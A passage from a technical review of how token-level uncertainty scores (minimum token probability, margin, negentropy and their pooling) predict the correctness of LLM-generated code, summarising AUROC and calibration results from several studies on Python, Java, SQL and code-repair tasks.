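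Smaller fixes may exist, but the difference is large enough to suggest that local slips are common on easy problems, while programs for contest problems often fail because the whole approach is wrong. The minimum token probability could still be useful for contest problems if a model's uncertainty about its approach also lowers the probability of some token, even though that token would not cause the failure.

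### Harmless doubts and long programs

The minimum depends on one token, so it can't distinguish a program with one low-probability token from a program with many. Suppose program C has ten tokens, all with probability 0.45. Its minimum is 0.45, slightly higher than A's 0.40, although A has only one low-probability token. The product of the token probabilities, by contrast, is 0.0003 for C and 0.365 for A.

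The least likely token may also have nothing to do with correctness. If a model gives the variable name `total` a probability of 0.30 and later writes `>=` with a probability of 0.71, the minimum is 0.30, and it would still be 0.30 if the probability of `>=` fell to 0.40. A word in a comment can also set the minimum. According to Lin and colleagues, a correct token can have a low probability because several continuations are equally good, or because the right one is rare in the training data, such as unusual syntax or formatting.

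Greedy decoding makes this problem worse. It always writes the most likely token, so if that token has probability $p$, no alternative can have more than $p$, and there must be at least $1/p$ candidates. If two operators share all the probability, the one the model writes has at least 0.50. If five variable names are equally likely, the one it writes has 0.20. Very low minimums therefore come only from places with many options, where the choice often doesn't matter. An even split between `>=` and `>` is about as uncertain as a choice between two options can be, but a single variable name at 0.45 would set the minimum instead. With sampling, the minimum can be very low even where there are only two options, because the model sometimes picks an unlikely token.

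Length is another problem. If a share $q$ of tokens falls below some threshold and the tokens are independent, the chance that a program of $L$ tokens has at least one below it is

$$P(\text{MTP} < \text{threshold}) = 1 - (1-q)^L.$$

If 1% of tokens have a probability below 0.5, a 50-token program has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 300-token program has a 95% chance. A minimum-probability threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept most of the short programs and reject nearly all of the long ones, even if short and long programs worked equally often.

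Setting the probability in the same formula to one half gives the fraction of all tokens that fall below the median minimum, $q = 1 - 2^{-1/L}$, or about $0.69/L$. This fraction is 1.4% for 50-token programs and 0.23% for 300-token programs.

Real tokens aren't independent, and low-probability ones probably cluster in the difficult parts of a program, which would make the length effect weaker than the formula suggests. Length may also help predict failure, as it may for the product of token probabilities. The minimum is less sensitive to length than the product. If every token has probability 0.98, going from 50 to 300 tokens divides the product by more than 150 and leaves the minimum unchanged.

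### Averaging the few least certain tokens

A compromise is to average over only the few least certain tokens. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and still keeps the many confident tokens from masking the uncertain ones. Lin and colleagues propose two such scores.

Lowest-K token probability is the arithmetic mean of the $K$ lowest token probabilities in a program. The Kneedle algorithm chooses $K$ for each program by sorting the probabilities from lowest to highest and finding the position where the curve flattens after a steep rise. In program A the curve jumps from 0.40 to 0.99, so $K$ is 2 and the score is 0.695. Long A gets the same score.

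Attention-weighted uncertainty changes the selection of tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Lin and colleagues add up how much attention the later tokens give to token $t$, add 1, and call the result $w_t$. They then rank the tokens by

$$w_t\,(1 - p_t)$$

and average the plain probabilities of the top $K$. A doubtful token that much of the later code draws on is more likely to be included than one that hardly affects the rest.

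*Code Is More Than Text* uses entropy instead of the probability of the chosen token. Its top-$K$ token entropy is the mean of the $K$ highest token entropies in the program, with $K = 5$ by default. Setting $K = 1$ gives the maximum entropy, which, like the minimum token probability, depends only on the most uncertain token. Setting $K$ to the number of tokens gives the mean entropy.

In the experiment, five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters used greedy decoding to write Python programs for HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of 1,000 problems from APPS, a collection of competition-style tasks. The AUROC values below are averages over the four sets of problems.

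| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Top-5 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 |
| Devstral-Small-2505 | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.655 |

Top-5 entropy beat the mean in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, and the maximum in 18. The clearest exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B on HumanEval, where the maximum scored 0.678 and top-5 entropy 0.591. That model failed only about nine of the 164 problems, so the result is very noisy. The maximum alone was only slightly better than the mean, so most of the gain over the mean came from using several uncertain tokens instead of one. In a smaller test on four other languages, top-5 entropy beat the maximum by at most 0.013.

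AUROC levels off above $K = 5$ but must eventually fall, because at the largest possible $K$ the score becomes the mean entropy, which has an average AUROC of only 0.563. Routine tokens eventually dilute the useful ones, but a few extra tokens aren't enough to lower AUROC noticeably. Top-5 entropy also keeps some of the length effect, since a longer program has more chances to contain five very uncertain tokens.

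The same tables list a baseline called "Max Probability". The highest token probability would be close to 1 for nearly every program and therefore useless as a score, so the name probably refers to the largest uncertainty, which would make it equivalent to minimum token probability. If so, minimum token probability averaged 0.574 and mean token probability 0.561, another small difference.

*Code Is More Than Text* also proposes a score that combines top-5 entropy with the agreement between several plans the model writes in plain language and the share of self-written tests that the program passes. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best existing method on each model. Entropy may contribute little to this result. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing entropy lowered AUROC by only 0.002, while removing the tests lowered it by 0.131.

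### The minimum on code revision

Lin and colleagues compared the minimum, lowest-K and attention-weighted scores with the geometric and arithmetic means. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all with greedy decoding, on three tasks that involve revising existing code. Two of the tasks were to repair 777 ordinary bugs and 1,041 security vulnerabilities, all in JavaScript or TypeScript. The third, called code refinement, was to carry out 900 requests from human reviewers of code in nine languages.

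Lin and colleagues judged correctness in all of these tasks without test suites. They counted a revision as correct if it matched the reference exactly or, by a more lenient measure called "edit progress", if it brought the code any closer to the reference. For vulnerabilities, they also used a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, to check whether the revision removed the original warning and caused no new ones.

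Most token probabilities in the revisions were close to 1 and a few were far lower, as the weakest-link argument assumes. Lin and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation between score and correctness, to measure how well each score ranked the revisions. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best. For code refinement, the "minimum" column covers all three scores based on the least certain tokens.

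| Task | Measure of correctness | Minimum | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | exact match | 0.26–0.45 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Bug repair | edit progress | 0.24–0.37 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Vulnerability repair | edit progress | 0.08–0.31 | 0.04–0.27 |
| Vulnerability repair | static checks | 0.00–0.18 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Code refinement | exact match | 0.25–0.48 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Code refinement | edit progress | 0.22–0.39 | 0.31–0.45 |

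These figures can be converted to AUROC. If no two scores are equal and a share $r$ of the revisions is correct, then

$$\tau_b = (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{2r(1-r)}.$$

About a third of the bug repairs matched exactly. At that rate, the AUROC was roughly 0.70 to 0.84 for minimum token probability and 0.60 to 0.79 for the means, so the minimum ranked bug repairs better. About 60% of the vulnerability repairs passed the static checks, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.63 for the minimum and 0.52 to 0.59 for the means. No score did much better than guessing on those checks. The means did better than the minimum on code refinement.

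Lin and colleagues attribute the refinement result to the wider range of acceptable answers. A reviewer's comment can often be met in several ways, so a low token probability may only reflect a choice between good options. This explanation fits edit progress better than exact match, which counts a good alternative as wrong. Another possibility is that open-ended requests produce several doubtful tokens per revision, and a mean includes them all.

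In general, exact match probably overstates how well the minimum predicts errors. If the model gives `total` and `result` similar probabilities, it may well pick the name the reference doesn't use, and exact match then counts the revision as a failure. A test suite would accept either name. Of the three measures, the static checks are the closest to a test of behaviour, and the minimum's results were weakest on them.

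#### Separation and calibration

Lin and colleagues also measured separation with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn the distribution for incorrect revisions into the one for correct revisions. For exact match on bug repair, it was 0.13 to 0.26 for the minimum and 0.01 to 0.03 for the means with most models. Much of this gap comes from the scale of the scores. Stretching scores that lie between 0.95 and 1 to cover the range from 0 to 1 would multiply the distance by 20 without changing the ranking.

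Next, they applied Platt scaling, with one curve for each task. They reported ECE, the Brier score and bin coverage, which is the number of bins, out of ten equal ones, that contain at least one revision. A coverage of 1 means all revisions get about the same probability.

For Llama 3.1 8B on bug repair, judged by exact match, minimum token probability had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean (0.16 against 0.21), although its ECE was slightly worse (0.05 against 0.03). Given the model's success rate of 32.9%, the Brier scores correspond to skill scores of about 0.28 for the minimum and 0.05 for the mean. The ECE comparison also has to account for coverage, because the mean's scores filled only two bins and the minimum's filled nine.

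The other models followed a similar pattern on bug repair. Minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 and the best Brier score for every model, and its scores spread over five to nine bins. The means never filled more than four bins, and the arithmetic mean's scores all fell into a single bin for five of the 14 models. On vulnerability repair, judged by static checks, the arithmetic mean's scores fell into a single bin for 11 models, and the minimum's did for two.

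On code refinement, using one calibration curve per task worked badly for every score. The expected calibration error (ECE) for exact match was 0.06 to 0.21 with minimum token probability and 0.11 to 0.31 with the mean-based scores, excluding cases where the mean-based scores collapsed.

The minimum was better calibrated than the means on this task, which is odd because the means ranked the revisions better. The fitting method is a likely reason. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to the raw scores, with a penalty on steep slopes. The means crowd together just below 1 and need a very steep curve, so the penalty flattens it and every revision gets nearly the same probability. Spreading the means over a wider range before fitting might have removed much of the minimum's lead. Isotonic regression, a calibration method that uses only the order of the scores, would allow a fairer comparison,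 but Lin and colleagues report it only for the minimum.

#### Separate curves for different kinds of revision

Lin and colleagues used local Platt scaling, which fits a separate curve to each group of similar examples instead of one curve to the whole task. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean different things for different kinds of revision. They grouped the examples by raw score and by embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces from text. A revision that fits no group gets either the probability from the task-wide curve or its raw score.

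This helped most on code refinement. With edit progress as the measure, the ECE of the minimum token probability fell for 12 of the 14 models, by up to 0.16, and nine models reached 0.10 or lower. On bug repair, ECE also fell for 12 models, but only by 0.01 to 0.05.

These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues chose the grouping settings that gave the best final results. They could find nearly the same settings with 20% to 40% of the refinement test set, so a team would need some labelled examples from its own work.

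Wider coverage gives a team more usable thresholds. With CodeLlama-70B on bug repair, no revision had a calibrated mean above 0.44 for exact match, so a team could not require at least a 60% chance of a revision being right. The scores based on the least certain tokens, with local scaling, allowed thresholds up to 0.73.

### Finding the faulty line

If a single low-probability token often caused the failure, low probabilities should also show where the mistake is. Gros and Devanbu tested this with their repaired programs. They counted a token as wrong if the fix changed it or inserted something just before it, and a line as wrong if it contained a wrong token. They scored each line by its minimum token probability. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate correct lines or tokens from wrong ones.

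| Model that wrote the code | Level | AUROC | Raw skill score | Skill score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | line | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | token | 0.61 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | line | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | token | 0.52 | −0.62 | 0.00 |

The raw minimum was better calibrated than either mean but did worse than giving every line the same probability. Platt scaling brought ECE down to 0.01 or less, mostly by moving all the predictions close to the overall share of correct lines. After scaling, every pooling method had little skill, so none could lead by much. A small classifier trained on the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter model did much better, with line-level AUROCs of 0.78 for GPT-4o's code and 0.83 for Qwen's.

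This may be partly because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once a model has chosen a wrong approach, the lines that carry it out can have high probabilities, even though a fix has to replace them. Correct lines can also contain a variable name to which the model assigned a low probability.

Minimum token probability may be poor at identifying which lines contain bugs but still good at identifying which programs do. For example, a low-probability token in line 2 can be a useful warning about a program whose bug is in line 9, but it is a false alarm in a line-level test.

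## Probability margin and token entropy

Sequence probability and minimum token probability use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Probability margin also uses the runner-up, which is the second most likely token at the same position. Bouchard and colleagues define it as the average gap between the two:

$$\text{PM}(y;x) = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L}{L}, \qquad \text{where } g_j = p_{j,1} - p_{j,2}$$

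In the age-check example, the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.71 and `>` 0.24, so the margin at that position is 0.47. If the model instead spread the remaining 0.29 over many tokens, with none above 0.02, the margin would be at least 0.69. The token probability is 0.71 in both cases, so it can't distinguish one serious alternative from many weak ones.

### From labelling texts to scoring programs

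The idea of a probability margin comes from active learning, where a system chooses which examples a person should label next. Margin sampling chooses the examples whose two most likely labels have the closest probabilities.

Bouchard and colleagues credit the score to *RED-CT* (Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues, 2024). In the RED-CT system, an LLM labels texts such as tweets and headlines, and human experts relabel those with the lowest confidence scores. The confidence score is the difference between the log probabilities of the top two labels at a single position. This difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.40 and 0.35 give the same score as 0.08 and 0.07.

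An average of plain gaps, as in Bouchard and colleagues' formula, appeared slightly earlier in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). Wang and Zhou had Google's PaLM-2 Large write ten solutions to each of 100 maths problems, and for each problem they kept the solution with the highest average margin over the tokens of its final answer. Of the solutions they kept, 72% were correct, compared with 51% when they chose by length-normalised log-probability. Most of the improvement probably came from scoring only the final answer, because they report that plain token probability did only slightly worse than the margin. A program has no short final answer, so its margin is averaged over every token, including brackets and indentation.

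The evidence for using the runner-up's probability is better in text classification. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, tested three models on three labelling tasks from computational social science. They scored each confidence measure by how quickly a person would find the wrong labels when checking the least confident ones first. The log gap between the top two labels averaged 64.2 and the top label's probability averaged 57.9, compared with about 50 for random checking.

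The log gap won six of the nine comparisons, but including the runner-up label's probability may not explain all of its advantage. Any probability the model puts on words outside the list of labels lowers the top label's probability but is not counted in the log gap.

### When the runner-up matters

The probability margin is small whenever the second most likely token is nearly as likely as the first, whether or not swapping them would change what the program does. Replacing `>=` with `>` would change it, so a small margin there is a warning sign. If the top two tokens are the variable names `total` and `result`, the margin is equally small, but the program works with either.

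In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for where generated programs go wrong. They ran a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on HumanEval with greedy decoding, then compared the structure of each failed program with the reference solution. Annotators marked the first token where the logic diverged, ignoring differences in variable names and comments. In one program, the model wrote `>` where the reference had `>=`. The correct token was commonly the model's second or third choice, so a strong runner-up can be the right one.

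The 46 marked tokens had a median entropy of 1.26, compared with 0.03 for the other 2,889. But the other tokens had a mean of 0.30, ten times their median, so some of them must also have been very uncertain. All the tokens came from failed programs, so the comparison helps to locate a mistake in a program known to be wrong, but it doesn't show that working programs have fewer uncertain tokens.

Some tokens, such as those in comments, can't affect whether a program works. *Code Is More Than Text* reports an AUROC of 0.716 for entropy measured on code tokens alone and 0.375 for comment tokens alone, so programs with more uncertain comments were more likely to pass. Comments are easy to leave out, but telling a harmless choice of name from a risky choice of operator requires some understanding of the program.

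Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained small classifiers to predict correctness from a model's internal states. Selecting which tokens' states to use, including by token entropy, brought no consistent gain over using the state at one fixed position. That would make sense if many high-entropy tokens are choices that don't affect whether the code is correct.

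### How much the runner-up can add

To continue the example of programs A and B, suppose the runner-up has 0.005 beside each 0.99, 0.35 beside the 0.40 and 0.05 beside each 0.90. (*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the last two pairs to illustrate an unclear and a clear choice.) The gaps are 0.985, 0.05 and 0.85, so A's margin is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.985 + 0.05}{10} \approx 0.89$$

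and B's is 0.85. Long A, with 99 confident tokens, gets 0.98. If the runner-up to A's doubtful token had 0.05 instead of 0.35, A's margin would rise by only 0.03, and long A's by 0.003. Averaging dilutes a close contest just as it dilutes a low probability.

There is also a limit on how far the margin can move away from the average token probability, $m$. Under greedy decoding $p_{j,1}$ is the token probability $p_j$. The runner-up has at least 0 and at most $1 - p_j$, because the probabilities add up to 1. The gap at each position is therefore between $2p_j - 1$ and $p_j$, and averaging over all positions gives

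$$2m - 1 \le \text{PM} \le m.$$

This follows from the definitions and is not a published finding. If $m$ is 0.95, the margin is between 0.90 and 0.95. When most token probabilities are close to 1, $m$ is also close to the geometric mean. This helps explain why probability margin and length-normalised sequence probability perform so similarly, with AUROCs less than 0.04 apart in all 15 of Bouchard and colleagues' comparisons.

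The bound can't be the whole explanation, though, because the programs' averages may be so close together that small changes reorder them, which would change the AUROC. If one program has $m = 0.98$ and another has $m = 0.95$, the margin can't reverse their order, because the second falls short of 1 by more than twice as much as the first. If the first program has $m = 0.96$ instead, the margin can reverse their order.

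The order probably stays similar because the runner-up takes a similar share of the leftover probability in most programs. If it took the same share $c$ at every position, the margin would be

$$\text{PM} = m - c(1 - m),$$

which always rises with $m$ and therefore gives exactly the same ranking. In the example, $c$ is 0.50 everywhere except at A's doubtful token, where it is 0.58.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the margin only at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 across four models. This was always within 0.04 of the AUROC of the top token's probability at the same position, so including the runner-up's probability added very little there either.

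The bound doesn't hold for sampled programs, because the model may write a token other than the most probable one. If it samples `>`, which has a probability of 0.24, the margin at that position is still 0.47. Margin and entropy describe how clear the choice was, regardless of which token the model wrote.

### Token entropy

The margin ignores every token below second place. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

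$$H_j = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Commercial services return only a few alternatives, if any, so Bouchard and colleagues calculate entropy from the top $K$. They first rescale these probabilities to add up to 1:

$$p^{(K)}_{j,k} = \frac{p_{j,k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{j,i}}, \qquad \text{TE@}K(t_j) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{(K)}_{j,k} \log p^{(K)}_{j,k}$$

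The largest possible value is $\log K$. Dividing by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives the token negentropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model is more confident:

$$\text{TN@}K(t_j) = 1 - \frac{\text{TE@}K(t_j)}{\log K}$$

Average token negentropy is the mean of this value over all positions, and minimum token negentropy is the lowest value at any position.

The position that counts as most uncertain can depend on whether we use token probability, margin or negentropy. The four positions below are invented examples, with $K = 3$ for the negentropy.

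| Position | Top three probabilities | Token probability | Margin | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | 0.71, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Near-tie between two | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Near-tie between three | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One favourite, 30 others at 0.02 | 0.40, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Both near-ties have the same margin, but the three-way near-tie has lower negentropy. In the last row, tokens outside the top three hold more than half of the probability, so dropping them and rescaling makes the most likely token look dominant. This position has the highest negentropy in the table even though its token probability is only 0.40.

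That could remove some false alarms, because a token position with thirty low-probability alternatives is probably one where several names or wordings would work.

Negentropy scores computed with different values of $K$ aren't comparable. For example, an even split between two tokens has a negentropy of 0.37 with $K = 3$ and 0.70 with $K = 10$.

### What to measure and how to pool it

Each of these scores is the average or minimum of one measure (probability, margin or negentropy) over all positions. The table gives all six combinations for the example programs, with $K = 2$ for negentropy because the example specifies only two probabilities per position.

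| Measure | Pooling | A | B | Long A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Margin | average | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Negentropy | average | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Token probability | minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Margin | minimum | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Negentropy | minimum | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Long A ranks first and B last under all three averages, but B ranks first under all three minimums. In this example, the order depends only on the pooling rule.

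Scores based on a program's least confident tokens sometimes work better than averages over all its tokens. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, Bouchard and colleagues' three average-based scores have AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.58, while their two minimum-based scores have 0.76 and 0.77. Rathnasuriya and Yang found mixed results when they compared the average token probability with the average over each program's least confident 10% of tokens. They used a t-statistic, which divides the gap between passing and failing programs by the gap's statistical noise. Using only the least confident tokens raised the t-statistic for all four models on HumanEval+, for instance from 3.2 to 4.1 for CodeLlama, but lowered it for three of the four on MBPP+.

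Bouchard and colleagues tested every combination in the table except the minimum margin, with the geometric mean in place of the average token probability. The missing score would be

$$\min_{j}\,(p_{j,1} - p_{j,2}).$$

No published work appears to test the minimum margin on general-purpose code, although text-to-SQL work may include such a test. *Can Large Language Models Unveil the Mysteries?* (2025) describes a method called "minimum margin decoding", but its formula averages the margins instead of taking the smallest.

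A test would be worthwhile because the runner-up token's probability can affect the score much more under this pooling rule. The bound that keeps the average margin close to the average token probability is loose at low probabilities. If a program's minimum token probability is 0.50, its minimum margin can be anything from 0 to 0.50.

The minimum margin could also correct a weakness of minimum token probability under greedy decoding, which is that it can flag a token with no close alternative. Suppose a program contains a variable name with probability 0.45, with no alternative above 0.05, and an operator with probability 0.51, whose closest alternative has probability 0.48. The variable name has the lowest probability, but the operator has the smallest margin. But two equally good variable names would also produce a margin near 0, and most long programs probably contain at least one such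 tie.

### Triggering extra reasoning

Margin and entropy can also guide a model while it is writing. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the model's uncertainty at the first token of each new line, after any indentation, using either one minus the margin or the entropy divided by its maximum. If uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model writes several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate for the next line, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest average margin. Otherwise, the model generates the line greedily.

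With a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, this raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 48.1% to 55.5% with the entropy trigger and 56.1% with the margin trigger. On MHPP, which has 210 harder Python problems, the pass rate was 26.2% with entropy and 25.7% with margin. The triggers differ by only one problem on each benchmark, so these results can't show which is better. With Qwen2.5-Coder, both triggers solved only about one more HumanEval problem than greedy decoding. Very low thresholds made results worse than greedy decoding, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to unnecessary reasoning on easy lines.

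The margin trigger responds strongly to a tie between two tokens, while the entropy trigger responds strongly only when many tokens are likely. Entropy reaches its maximum only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, roughly the size of DeepSeek-Coder's, an even split between two tokens scores only 0.07 on the entropy scale but the maximum of 1 on the margin scale. The entropy trigger worked best with thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3, and reaching even 0.2 takes about eight equally likely tokens. At least three quarters of the mistakes that He and colleagues located had an entropy below 0.2.

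Zhu and colleagues also used the average margin to choose between whole programs. The model wrote several programs, each after some reasoning, and they kept the one with the highest average. This method solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 40.8% for a single program written after reasoning. They argue that the average over a long program is a poor indicator of whether the program works, so they apply it one line at a time.

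The system by He and colleagues learns a separate entropy threshold for each model and checks every token, not just the first on each line. When entropy exceeds the threshold, the system tries the top three tokens, lets the model continue each for a few tokens, and keeps the one whose continuation has the highest average log-probability. It did this at about 7% of positions and raised pass rates across nine small models by an average of 3.6 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 7.6 on MBPP+. He and colleagues did not compare it with Zhu and colleagues' method because that method had no official implementation and Zhu and colleagues' paper omitted details needed to reproduce it.

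## The scores compared on Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard and colleagues tested most of these scores on the same 8,555 programs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite each wrote one program for each of 1,711 problems, using greedy decoding.

The 1,055 Python problems are from LiveCodeBench and include 444 LeetCode problems that ask for a function. The 386 Java problems are MultiPL-E's translations of MBPP and cover basic work with strings, lists and arithmetic. The 270 SQL problems are from LiveSQLBench and range from queries on a single table to joins across several.

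The table shows the pass rate and the AUROC of four scores. LNSP stands for length-normalised sequence probability, and the last column is minimum token negentropy.

| Language | Model | Pass rate | LNSP | Minimum probability | Margin | Minimum negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.91 | 0.580 | 0.762 | 0.554 | 0.770 |
| Python | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.691 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.766 |
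| Python | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Python | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.768 |
| Python | GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.779 |
| Python | *average* | 0.70 | 0.704 | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.776 |
| Java | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.53 | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.644 |
| Java | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.51 | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.525 | 0.652 |
| Java | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.48 | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.601 | 0.674 |
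| Java | GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.640 | 0.653 |
| Java | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Java | *average* | 0.53 | 0.597 | 0.641 | 0.583 | 0.651 |
| SQL | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.45 | 0.529 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.623 |
| SQL | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.45 | 0.554 | 0.628 | 0.546 | 0.654 |
| SQL | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.658 | 0.641 | 0.629 | 0.712 |
| SQL | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.706 |
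| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQL | *average* | 0.33 | 0.613 | 0.644 | 0.596 | 0.676 |

### Which score ranks best

Excluding negentropy, minimum token probability has the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. It leads for all five models on Java, three on Python and three on SQL. Its average lead over length-normalised sequence probability is 0.05 on Python, 0.04 on Java and 0.03 on SQL.

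The lead of minimum token probability over length-normalised sequence probability comes almost entirely from the Gemini models. It averages 0.066 across their nine combinations, but only 0.003 across the six for the OpenAI models. On Python, excluding Gemini-2.5-Pro reduces the lead from 0.049 to 0.015.

Probability margin has the lowest average of the three scores in every language. It trails length-normalised sequence probability in 11 of the 15 combinations, though usually by less than 0.03.

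Minimum token negentropy is the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language, by Bouchard and colleagues' count. Minimum token probability is best for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Python and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on Java, and average token negentropy is best for GPT-4o-mini on SQL. Minimum token negentropy beats both length-normalised sequence probability and probability margin in all 15. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it when there is only one program to score, although methods that compare several sampled programs usually do better.

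The scores differ in what they measure at each token and in how they combine these measurements across tokens. Averaging AUROC over all 15 combinations separates the two effects.

| Measure | Mean over all tokens | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.638 | 0.679 |
| Token negentropy | 0.639 | 0.701 |

The pooling method affects AUROC more than the choice between probability and negentropy. Using the lowest token score instead of the mean raises AUROC by 0.04 for probability and by 0.06 for negentropy. Switching from probability to negentropy raises AUROC by 0.02 when the lowest score is used and doesn't change it when the mean is used.

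Negentropy also takes the alternatives at each position into account, so a different token can rank as the most uncertain. Bouchard and colleagues don't report which tokens set the minimum, so it is unclear why this helps.

### How much is sampling error

Bouchard and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the token-based scores, but the number of passing and failing programs is enough to estimate them. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ is

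$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+\, n_-}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of programs that work and $n_-$ is the number that don't. $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random working programs both outscore one random broken program, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random working program outscores two random broken ones. For length-normalised sequence probability, this gives the following values.

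| Language and model | Working | Broken | AUROC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 538 | 517 | 0.757 | 0.015 | ±0.03 |
| Python, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 960 | 95 | 0.580 | 0.029 | ±0.06 |
| Java, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 205 | 181 | 0.588 | 0.029 | ±0.06 |
| SQL, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 122 | 148 | 0.554 | 0.035 | ±0.07 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 213 | 0.678 | 0.042 | ±0.08 |

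The smaller of the two groups, passing or failing programs, limits the precision of an AUROC. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote 1,055 Python programs, but only about 95 failed, so its AUROC is no more precise than the one for 386 Java programs. On SQL, the intervals for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash include 0.5, so length-normalised sequence probability may be no better than guessing for these models.

#### Two scores on the same programs

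These intervals are too wide for comparing two scores, because both scores rank the same programs. If the 270 SQL problems happen to include several broken queries that almost any score would catch, both AUROCs come out too high, but the gap between them barely changes. The gap depends only on the pairs of working and broken programs that the two scores order differently.

If both AUROCs have the same standard error and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the standard error of the gap is

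$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a standard error of 0.035 and no correlation, the 95% interval for the gap is ±0.10. A correlation of 0.5 narrows it to ±0.07, and 0.8 narrows it to ±0.04. The actual correlation is unknown because calculating it requires the scores of the individual programs. It is probably high between length-normalised sequence probability and probability margin, which behave similarly. It is probably lower between a mean and a minimum.

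A paired bootstrap avoids having to guess. It draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, with repeats, then recalculates both AUROCs and records the difference. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Rathnasuriya and Yang did this on the 378 tasks of MBPP+ to compare models before and after instruction tuning, and their intervals were about ±0.08. That is only slightly narrower than the formula gives for unrelated samples of this size, probably because the two versions of a model write different programs. Two scores for the same program should share much more of their error.

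Three of the leads that minimum token probability has over length-normalised sequence probability are too large to put down to chance, even if we ignore the pairing. They are 0.182 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, 0.082 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Python and, just barely, 0.084 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Java. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on SQL mean very little, and Bouchard and colleagues advise more caution with comparisons on SQL than on the other two languages.

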